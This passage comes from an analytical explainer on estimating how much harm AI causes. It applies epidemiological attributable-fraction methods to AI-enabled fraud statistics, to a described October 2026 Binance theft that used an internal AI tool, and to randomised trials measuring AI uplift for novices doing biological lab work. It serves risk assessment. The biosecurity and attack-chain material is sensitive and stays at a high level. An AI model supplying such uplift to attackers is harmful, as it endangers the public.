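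Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in who scam operations hire. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether damage from a given type of crime had risen by, say, 20%. These signs could show fairly quickly that criminals were adopting AI, but the panel would still have to estimate how much harm followed.

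### Events too rare to count

Analysts may have no past cases of a biological attack that killed thousands of people. Even so, a record with no such attacks makes a very high rate unlikely.

Suppose that attacks of a certain kind happen at a constant average rate of r per year, independently of one another. The probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

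e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 50 years without an attack, the upper bound on the attack rate is 3/50, or 0.06 a year (about one attack every 17 years). At any higher rate, the chance of at least one attack by now would have been over 95%. The true rate could be a thousand times lower, so 0.06 should not be used as an estimate.

Ruling out a rate above one attack per 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without an attack. The decades before a model's release do not help much in judging its effect, because the formula assumes a constant rate and the question is whether the rate has changed. If the model came out three years ago and there have been no attacks since, the upper bound on the new rate is 3/3, or one attack a year.

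In the earlier example, AI doubled the annual chance of an attack that would kill a million people, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. This would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the probability of three years without such an attack would fall only from 99.7% to 99.4%. Three years without one would be almost no evidence against the doubling. Researchers therefore have to estimate the risk of such attacks by studying the steps an attacker would need to complete.

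### AI in complaints and surveys

Counting the frauds that involved AI is a separate problem from estimating total fraud. In 2025 the FBI began to mark complaints as "AI Related". It marked 22,364 this way, about 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses.

The label means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Someone who lost money in a fake fund that promised to pick shares with AI could qualify, even if the scammers never used AI themselves. Someone who fell for an AI-written email without suspecting it would not. The share of losses with the label varies a good deal between types of crime:

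| Type of crime | All losses | Losses labelled "AI Related" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |

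Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the losses labelled as involving AI. The FBI writes that the gap between this figure and total investment fraud losses demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers had used no AI.

The Consumer Federation of America also estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. It multiplied the FBI's $893 million by the same 7.1, so the estimate is not independent evidence. The method assumes that victims who never complained would have mentioned AI as often as those who did. The $6.3 billion is part of the federation's $148 billion, because the FBI's AI label applies to complaints that are already in the FBI's total. The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion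 to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is therefore wrong to say that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

Gallup asked 472 people who had lost money to a scam in 2025, or who lived with someone who had, "Did the scam include any of the following?", followed by a list of features. Twelve percent said yes to the one Gallup describes as "AI or a deepfake". For a sample of that size, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

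The wording of the survey and the complaint form probably explains much of the difference between Gallup's 12% and the FBI's 2.2%. A victim who fills in a complaint form may not think to mention AI, whereas Gallup's respondents had to answer yes or no. The 12% is also a share of scams, so multiplying it by $68 billion wouldn't give the money lost to scams that used AI, because those scams may have been larger or smaller than average. The 12% doesn't measure how many of those scams would have happened without AI, either.

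Both figures depend on what victims noticed, and victims can easily miss the use of AI. A well-written email could come from a model or from a fluent writer. Scammers can also use AI to choose targets, translate messages or build a fake website without the victim knowing. A cloned voice works best when the victim believes it is the real person, so victims may be especially unlikely to report the most successful uses of AI in a survey.

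Other victims suspect AI when there was none. Scammers phoned grandparents pretending to be a grandchild in trouble long before voice cloning existed, and they often succeeded because the line was bad and the listener was frightened. A victim who has read about voice cloning may conclude that the scammer used it. Victims may also find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by advanced technology than by a stranger imitating a relative.

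### AI-written spam and the correction for errors

For email, researchers can examine the messages themselves. In *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran detectors of AI-written text on mail that the security company Barracuda had identified as spam or malicious. The detectors make mistakes, so the researchers calibrated them on mail sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote nearly all of that mail, so the researchers could count any message flagged as a false alarm.

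By April 2025, AI had generated an estimated 51% of spam but only about 14% of business email compromise messages. These are shares of messages, and some kinds of message do far more harm than others. In the FBI's data for 2025, phishing and spoofing produced nearly eight times as many complaints as business email compromise but only $216 million in losses, compared with $3 billion. Detecting AI-generated text also doesn't show whether a scammer used a model to write the whole message or only to correct the grammar.

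Two error rates are needed to correct a detector's results. The true-positive rate is the share of AI-written messages that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written messages that it flags by mistake. The messages it flags are a mixture of both kinds:

observed share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

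true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of all messages, catches 80% of AI-written messages, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The true share of AI-written messages is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 33%. In a batch of 1,000 messages, AI wrote 333. The detector catches 267 of them and wrongly flags 33 of the other 667, for a total of 300 flagged messages.

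The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in this example, but they don't when AI-written messages are rare. If the same detector flags 6% of messages, the true share is only 1.3%, because most of the flagged messages are false alarms. If its false-positive rate is 6% instead of 5%, the true share is zero, so an early report that "6% of phishing emails are AI-written" could be published about a month with no AI-written phishing emails.

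Emails sent before ChatGPT's release give a good estimate of the detector's false-positive rate, provided that human writing has not changed since. If scammers who write their own emails now imitate AI's polished style, the detector will raise more false alarms than it did on the older emails, and the corrected share will be too high. The true-positive rate is harder to estimate. Researchers can ask a model to write scam emails and count how many the detector catches, but criminals may use a different model or edit the text. If the detector catches a smaller proportion of their emails than it did in the test, the corrected share will be too low.

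The same correction applies to victims' reports, because victims also have to judge whether AI was involved. Gallup did not measure how often they are right, so the error rates in this table are invented, but each row is consistent with the 12% Gallup observed.

| Scams with AI that victims recognise | Scams without AI that victims wrongly attribute to it | True share of scams with AI |
|---|---|---|
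| 40% | 10% | 7% |
| 80% | 1% | 14% |
| 40% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 2% | 56% |

The true share could be anywhere from about half of Gallup's figure to more than four times that figure. Investigators could narrow the range by comparing what victims believed with the recordings, chat logs or software that police have seized from their scammers.

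## From AI involvement to an attributable share

Even if investigators knew which scams involved AI, they would still have to estimate how many AI caused. Epidemiologists have formulas for the share of disease cases that an exposure causes, and the same formulas work for fraud.

In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 people paid when AI wrote the scam emails, and 20 of 1,000 paid when the scammers wrote them. The risk ratio (RR) is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, here 3%/2% = 1.5. AI added ten victims, which is a third of the 30.

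To get the general formula, call the two probabilities P1 (with AI) and P0 (without). A number N of attempts with AI produces N × P1 victims, and the same attempts without AI would have produced N × P0. The attributable fraction among AI-involved cases is therefore

(N × P1 − N × P0) / (N × P1) = 1 − P0/P1 = (RR − 1)/RR

The attributable fraction is 9% at a risk ratio of 1.1, 50% at 2, 78% at 4.5 and 90% at 10. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, so whether the true ratio is 1.1 or 2 matters much more than whether it is 10 or 20.

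### Two formulas for the share of all cases

The population attributable fraction is the share of all scams, with or without AI, that would not have happened without AI. There are two common formulas for it. Morton Levin introduced the first to estimate how much lung cancer smoking causes, as Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) recount in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*. It uses p, the share of attempts that involve AI:

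p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

The second, from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen, uses p_c, the share of successful cases that involve AI:

p_c × (RR − 1)/RR

Miettinen's formula, the easier one to understand, multiplies the share of cases that involved AI by the fraction of those cases that AI caused.

Suppose scammers make 10,000 attempts, 10% of them with AI, and that AI doubles the success rate from 1% to 2%. The 9,000 attempts without AI produce 90 victims and the 1,000 with AI produce 20, for a total of 110. Without AI there would have been 100, so the attributable share is 10/110, or 9.1%. AI was involved in 20 of the 110 cases, so p_c is 18.2%. Both formulas give the right answer:

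Levin: 0.10 × 1 / (1 + 0.10 × 1) = 9.1%

Miettinen: 0.182 × 1/2 = 9.1%

Miettinen's and Levin's formulas agree whenever AI users and other scammers are otherwise alike, because then p_c = p × RR / (1 + p(RR − 1)). Substituting this into Miettinen's formula gives Levin's.

An analyst has to know which kind of share a published figure is. The estimate that AI generated 51% of spam describes attempts, so it belongs in Levin's formula. Gallup's finding that 12% of scams involved AI comes from households that lost money, so it belongs in Miettinen's:

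| Risk ratio | Share of AI-involved scams that AI caused | Share of all scams that AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 4.5 | 78% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 10.8% |

The ratio of 4.5 comes from one of the experiments on AI and human scammers covered later. The attributable share can never exceed 12%, the share of scams that involved AI, however large the ratio, because AI cannot have caused a scam in which nobody used it. Putting the 12% into Levin's formula by mistake would give 30% at a ratio of 4.5, which is two and a half times that limit.

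### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume a fixed number of attempts. If AI lets scammers send emails they would not otherwise have sent, some of the resulting harm is attributable to AI even at a risk ratio of 1, where the formulas give zero. The 12% ceiling would still apply, since the extra scams would also involve AI. The section on substitution covers changes in the number of attempts.

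The formulas also require a correct count of the cases that involved AI. Under the invented error rates in the previous section, Gallup's 12% could correspond to a true share anywhere from 7% to 56%. At a risk ratio of 2, the attributable share would be between 3.5% and 28%. That range is much wider than the one in the table for risk ratios from 2 to 4.5, so better detection of AI might improve the estimate more than another experiment on how persuasive AI is.

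The risk ratio also has to be for the same outcome as the cases. A ratio for clicking a link may not hold for sending money, because the victim has several more chances to become suspicious before paying.

### When skilled offenders adopt AI first

The assumption most likely to fail is that, without AI, scammers who use it would have done no better than those who don't. If skilled scammers adopt AI first, part of their higher success rate comes from skill, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

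In an invented example, skilled scammers succeed 4% of the time without AI and unskilled ones 1% of the time. AI multiplies both rates by 1.5. Most of the skilled group's attempts use AI, but few of the unskilled group's do.

| Attempts | Number | Success rate | Victims | Victims if nobody had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with AI | 1,600 | 6% | 96 | 64 |
| Skilled, without AI | 400 | 4% | 16 | 16 |
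| Unskilled, with AI | 400 | 1.5% | 6 | 4 |
| Unskilled, without AI | 7,600 | 1% | 76 | 76 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **194** | **160** |

AI caused 34 of the 194 cases, or 17.5%. An analyst who ignored skill would compare 102 victims from 2,000 attempts with AI (5.1%) to 92 victims from 8,000 attempts without it (1.15%). They would get a risk ratio of 4.4 instead of 1.5, and an attributable share of 41% instead of 17.5%.

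Confounding can also hide an effect. If only beginners used AI, their success rate would be 1.5%, compared with 4% for skilled scammers working without it, and AI would appear to make scams less likely to succeed.

An experiment that assigns AI at random can supply the correct risk ratio of 1.5, but with p = 20%, Levin's formula then gives 9.1%, about half the true share. The formula applies the increase to the average success rate, whereas in this example the people who use AI would have a higher one even without it. Miettinen's formula avoids this error because it starts from the proportion of cases that involved AI: 102/194 × 0.5/1.5 = 17.5%. Ferguson and colleagues show that the two formulas can give different results even when the risk ratio is unbiased, contrary to what Lin and Chen (2019) wrote in *Estimation and application of population attributable fraction in ecological studies*.

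Miettinen's formula can also give the wrong share when AI helps some people more than others, because it requires the risk ratio for the people who use AI. In a medical example from Ferguson and colleagues, high blood pressure multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.5 in active people and by 3 in inactive people. The ratio for the whole population, 2, gives an attributable share of 34.6%, but the correct share is 38.5%, because inactive people are more likely to have high blood pressure. Similarly, an experiment on beginners may give the wrong ratio for a crime that experienced gangs commit.

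### Cases and money

Suppose 12 of 100 scams involve AI and take $10,000 each, while the other 88 take $2,500 each. The scams involving AI account for 35% of the $340,000 lost. If the risk ratio is 2, AI caused 6% of the scams and about 18% of the losses.

Even the 18% is correct only if AI affects whether a scam succeeds but not how much each victim pays. If AI also raises the amount paid, the ratio has to compare the expected loss per attempt. An AI model that doubles the success rate and raises the average loss per victim by 50% triples the expected loss. Two-thirds of the money lost in AI-involved scams is then attributable to the model, compared with half when only the success rate is counted.

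The calculation also assumes that AI made as much difference to large scams as to small ones. Professional gangs might use AI in their biggest frauds but barely need it, while beginners depend on it to steal a few hundred dollars. In that case the attributable share of the money would be lower than 18%.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Suppose a gang phones people using a cloned voice and personal details from a data leak, and 20 people pay. Two of them would have paid without either, two needed only the cloned voice, two needed only the personal details, and 14 needed both.

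Without voice cloning, 16 of the 20 people would not have paid, so 80% of the cases are attributable to AI. The same calculation for the leak also gives 16 cases, or 80%. The two shares add up to 160% because each includes the 14 people who would not have paid if either the voice cloning or the leak had been missing. Removing both would prevent 18 cases, or 90%.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, describe the same effect in lung cancer among smokers who have worked with asbestos, and point out that it could make compensation exceed the loss. If the AI company and the company that leaked the data each paid 80% of a victim's $1,000 loss, the victim would receive $1,600. They propose counting the joint cases once and then deciding how to divide them, which they regard as a legal question, not a scientific one.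 The Shapley value would split the 14 joint cases equally, for a total of nine cases assigned to each cause.

Even if AI is found to have caused 80% of a type of fraud, other measures may therefore be able to prevent more than 20% of it. Here, better protection of personal data would prevent as many cases as a ban on voice cloning.

### Harm that AI brings forward

So far, a case has counted as attributable only if it would not have happened without AI. Greenland and Robins call these "excess" cases and distinguish them from the larger group of "etiologic" cases, in which the exposure played some causal part. The two differ when an exposure hastens a case that would have happened anyway.

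Their main example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess is six cases, or 25% of the total. The radiation might have caused those six and had nothing to do with the other 18. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years, moving six later cases into the 20-year period, in which case it harmed all 24 soldiers. The totals are the same either way, and Greenland and Robins stress that studying more soldiers would not show which happened. That would require knowing how radiation causes the disease.

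AI can also make fraud happen earlier. Suppose a gang has a list of 1,200 people, 1% of whom will pay when phoned. Without AI, the gang phones 100 people a month, starting in January, and finishes in December. With AI, it phones 200 a month and finishes in June.

| Date | Victims with AI | Victims without AI | Share of cases in excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| End of December | 12 | 12 | 0% |

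AI affected all 12 victims, because each paid earlier than they otherwise would have. Yet the excess share is 50% or zero, depending on when the analyst stops counting. (If the gang spends the second half of the year on a new list, AI has of course added victims as well.)

Greenland and Robins recommend measuring the change in timing directly where timing matters, for example as years of life lost. In this example the victims lose their money an average of three months early, which is a small harm compared with losing it at all. For a biological attack the delay could matter much more, since a few extra years might allow time to develop a vaccine or arrest the attackers. An estimate of attributable harm should therefore include the period it covers.

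### Single events

The formulas so far estimate how many cases AI caused. For a single victim, the corresponding quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have happened without AI, given that someone used AI and the harm happened. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) proves that this equals (RR − 1)/RR if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the outcome. For the bookkeeper, a risk ratio of 1.5 would then mean a one-in-three chance that the harm would not have happened without AI.

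The second condition is doubtful for scams, because polished AI prose may put off some people who would have trusted a clumsy email. Without that condition, (RR − 1)/RR is only a minimum, as *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes. With 30 victims in the AI group and 20 in the other, the probability could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. At 100%, all 30 victims of the AI email would have ignored a human's, and all 20 people who would have paid in response to a human's email ignored the AI's.

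Knowing more about the victims can raise the minimum share of cases attributable to AI. Suppose that among 1,000 older people, 40 pay when AI writes the email and 10 pay when a human does, while among 1,000 younger people, 10 pay when AI writes it and 40 when a human does. Each kind of email produces 50 victims, so the overall risk ratio is 1 and the formula gives zero. But at least 30 of the 40 older victims of AI-written emails would not have paid without AI, so at least 30 of the 50 AI-involved cases, or 60%, are attributable to AI. The marginal risk is still zero because 30 fewer younger people pay when AI writes the email.

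#### The legal threshold

In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A probability above 50% corresponds to a risk ratio above 2, and some American courts have applied that threshold. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists several, including a federal court in New York that said in 2001 that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if the ratio is above 2.

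The rule would produce crude results for scams. At a ratio of 1.5, none of the 30 victims could recover their money from an AI company, even though AI caused ten of the losses. At a ratio of 3, all 30 could, although ten of them would have lost their money anyway. Greenland and Robins discuss an alternative that Orrin Hatch proposed in the 1980s for people with radiation-induced cancer. Each person would receive the attributable fraction of full compensation. At a ratio of 1.5, each scam victim would get back a third of their loss, and the company would pay for ten losses in total.

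A ratio below 2 also does not prove that the exposure probably made no difference. In the leukaemia example the ratio is 24/18, or 1.33, but the radiation may have harmed all 24 soldiers. The epidemiology chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, warned that the doubling rule is unreliable when an exposure speeds up a disease. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this, arguing that researchers can calculate the ratio separately for different periods after exposure. That would help in many cases, but Greenland and Robins describe an exception in which an exposure halves the remaining life of everyone in a group. The death rate can then be exactly twice the normal rate in every period, so the formula gives 50% even though the exposure hastened every death.

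#### The same formula for heatwaves

Climate scientists use the expression 1 − P0/P1 for extreme weather. If a heatwave of a given severity would have a 1% chance each year without human emissions (P0) and has a 5% chance now (P1), the attributable fraction is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80%. Scientists can estimate P0 by running climate models without the emissions.

Nobody has a comparable model of criminals, so P0 for a major cyberattack is largely a matter of judgement. P0 also depends on how the analyst defines the event. "A theft of more than $1 billion from some cryptocurrency exchange this year" was much more likely to happen without AI than "this theft, from this exchange, by this route".

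### The Binance theft of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* *Vibe Coding*, describe the main steps from the company's report:

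1. In June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advert and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
2. In September, a fake recruiter approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
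3. On October 20, the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that authorises withdrawals. They emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes, and then moved on to others.

The third step clearly makes the theft AI-involved, but there is less evidence that the hackers used AI of their own. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, listed "AI techniques" among their methods, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). Security experts suspect that the hackers used models to research targets and deceive employees, but this is unconfirmed, according to Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026).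 Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI is "just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). His claim is about hacking in general and doesn't show what AI contributed to this theft.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the Binance hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says none of the other elements of the attack required an AI model: a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad.

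Segal is probably right about those steps, since criminals used all of these methods before modern AI. But AI's share of the responsibility may still have been large, because each step of the attack depended on the one before. The whole $6.3 billion is attributable to the AI tool if the hackers could not have got past the third step without it, and none of it is if they could easily have reached the two developers some other way.

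Suppose the hackers had a 40% chance of completing the theft with the AI tool once they controlled the second engineer's computer. The attributable share depends on what their chance would have been without the tool. The 40% is invented, because Binance has not published anything from which to estimate either probability.

| Chance of success without the tool | Probability that the tool was necessary | Expected attributable loss |
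|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | $0 |
| 30% | 25% | $1.6 billion |
| 20% | 50% | $3.2 billion |
| 10% | 75% | $4.7 billion |
| 0% | 100% | $6.3 billion |

By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds. If the owners get all of that back, the figures in the last column fall by 45%.

The hackers' record suggests that they had some chance of succeeding without the tool. The FBI has linked the same group to the theft of $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, when the group had no access to Binance's tools. However, good language models already existed by then, so the Bybit theft doesn't show what the group could do without modern AI. The hackers also had nine days between the third step and the theft, and had already spent months on the attack, so they might have had time to try another route.

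If the hackers also used AI to make the fake recruiter more convincing, AI's total effect would be larger. Suppose this multiplied the second step's chance of success by 1.2, and the internal tool multiplied the chance of the rest succeeding by 1.33 (from 30% to 40%). The combined risk ratio would be 1.6, and the probability that the theft would not have happened without AI would be 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, compared with 25% for the tool alone.

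The choice of baseline matters here as well. A company that makes language models would want to know whether its model helped the hackers. If the hackers needed only Binance's tool for the third step, stricter refusals in that model would not have affected it. Binance would want to know what would have happened if the tool had been unable to reach other employees' systems. It should not treat the tool as the only cause, though, because the excessive permission or the malware in the coding test may have been just as necessary. In that case, fixing any one of them would have prevented the theft.

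This one case could change the apparent scale of AI-related crime, depending on how statisticians classify it. The $6.3 billion is seven times the $893 million in losses that the FBI labelled "AI Related" for all of 2025. A total of AI-involved losses would include the full $6.3 billion, even if the hackers could have succeeded without AI.

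## Randomised trials of AI help with biological laboratory work

Researchers can estimate by experiment how likely people are to succeed at laboratory work with and without AI. In an uplift trial, they give one group AI models and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, assign both groups the same work, and count how many people in each succeed. Nobody can rerun the Binance theft without the AI tool, so any figure for the hackers' chance of success without it is a guess. Uplift trials matter most for biological weapons, because attacks are too rare to measure AI's effect by counting them.

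### How an uplift trial works

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. To test whether AI could help novices, they accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques. Of the 153 people they recruited, 81% were undergraduates and half came from fields related to biology. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study.

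All participants took safety training and a four-hour course on using language models before anyone knew who would get AI, so the course could not leave one group better prepared than the other.

An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Random assignment avoids the confounding described in the previous section, where skilled scammers adopted AI first, because an unusually talented participant was equally likely to end up in either group. The groups can still differ by chance, but the statistical tests allow for that.

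The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post questions. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI-written summaries in search results, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend for help. The AI group had the same resources plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the comparison measures what AI adds to internet access. These models ran without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests.

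Each participant worked alone on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

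Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scorers did not. Scorers who expect AI to help might otherwise favour the AI group in borderline cases. Two coordinators collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the two groups' samples before passing them on.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered a primary outcome, the result on which they would mainly judge it: completion of the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Without such a commitment, researchers can test many outcomes and emphasise whichever looks best. Even if AI had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5% level would give at least one false positive 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The researchers relaxed the pass mark for producing the virus after the study had ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

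They also analysed all participants in the groups the statistician had assigned them to, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions, and counted those 25 as failures. To see why this matters, suppose 30 of 100 people succeed in each group, but AI gives such confusing advice that 25 of the others in the AI group give up. An analyst who excluded those 25 people would compare 30 out of 75 (40%) with 30 out of 100 (30%) and wrongly conclude that AI had helped.

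### Four completions against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. The closest was growing cells, which also illustrates how much the choice of analysis can matter:

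| Outcome | Internet plus AI | Internet alone | Risk ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, everyone | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The two groups lost similar numbers of people (13 and 12), so dropout probably does not explain the result for regular attenders. But that result is one of several secondary comparisons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for studies like this one, proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither result for growing cells is close to meeting it.

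AI seems to have helped more with starting tasks than with finishing them. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers' statistical model gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

Errors in the models' advice, recorded in the chat logs, may explain why this progress did not lead to more completions. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single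 AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why the trial could miss a real effect

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. This required about 75 people in each group, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Outside forecasters also expected much higher completion rates than the trial produced. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

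| | Internet alone | Internet plus AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The planners assumed completion rates that would have produced about 14 completions in the internet group and 31 in the AI group. The actual numbers were five and four, so small that two more completions in the AI group would have reversed the result, raising the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

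Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the internet group's actual completion rate. They expressed the size of the effect as an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of probabilities. In the internet group, five people finished and 71 did not, so the odds were 5/71, or 0.070. An odds ratio of 2 doubles this to 0.141, and converting back to a probability gives

0.141 / (1 + 0.141) = 12.3%

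If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI raised the rate to 17.4%, an odds ratio of 3, the chance was 73%.

By a rough calculation, detecting the rise to 12.3% with 90% power would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part. The stricter threshold of 0.005 would require about 75% more people than that. Researchers could instead make success more common by giving people more time or setting easier tasks, though easier tasks may resemble a real attack less.

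### Which effects the trial makes unlikely

The trial did not find that AI helped novices complete the core sequence, but this does not show that AI had no effect. The confidence interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. On the primary outcome alone, the trial therefore cannot rule out the ratio of 2.15 it was designed to detect, or the forecasters' ratio of 2.25.

The trial is more informative about the absolute increase. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. The planners' 21.6 points and the forecasters' 15 are both far above this range. A completion rate of 27% or 40% in the AI group would almost certainly have produced many more than four successes. AI is therefore unlikely to greatly increase a novice's absolute chance of success, at least for these tasks and with the models of mid-2025.

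A small absolute gain could still matter if enough people tried. An increase of seven percentage points would mean, on average, less than one additional success among ten novices but 70 among 1,000. A later section covers how to convert such figures into expected harm.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in ability between participants. The estimated risk ratio is 1.32 for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, including tasks outside the trial (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helps with a typical task is 85.5%.

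The 1.42 is an estimate for individual tasks, not the trial's main result, and the researchers chose this analysis after they had seen how few people finished. It also assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimates for others. Tasks that almost everyone failed contribute little information, but they may be the ones that stop a real attacker.

Even so, the pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial. By the formula in the previous section, a risk ratio of 1.42 means that 30% of the AI group's successes on a typical task would not have happened without AI. At the upper limit of 2.62, the share is 62%. A ratio below 1 would mean that AI prevents more successes than it causes. Ratios above 2.62 have only a small probability under the model, so it is fair to conclude that modest help is likely and very large help is unlikely, but not that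 AI makes no difference.

### Answering questions and doing the work

The result surprised many experts because AI models had done well on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). One of the trial's senior researchers works at METR, an evaluation organisation.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only on a computer. The study used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and eight sets of difficult biology questions and programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts without AI were available for four of the sets, and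 novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

The study has weaknesses, but they are unlikely to explain all of such a large effect. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. Alternating lets researchers compare people with themselves, but what someone learns from AI on one question may help with the next. With only ten people, the results also depend heavily on their individual abilities. Another 47 people, who could program, each typically did one longer task with or without AI. Some participants also found questions from two of the test sets online.

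The novices' better performance than the experts should also be treated with some caution, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Poor comparisons with humans are common in AI research. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models and found that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences in performance reliably.

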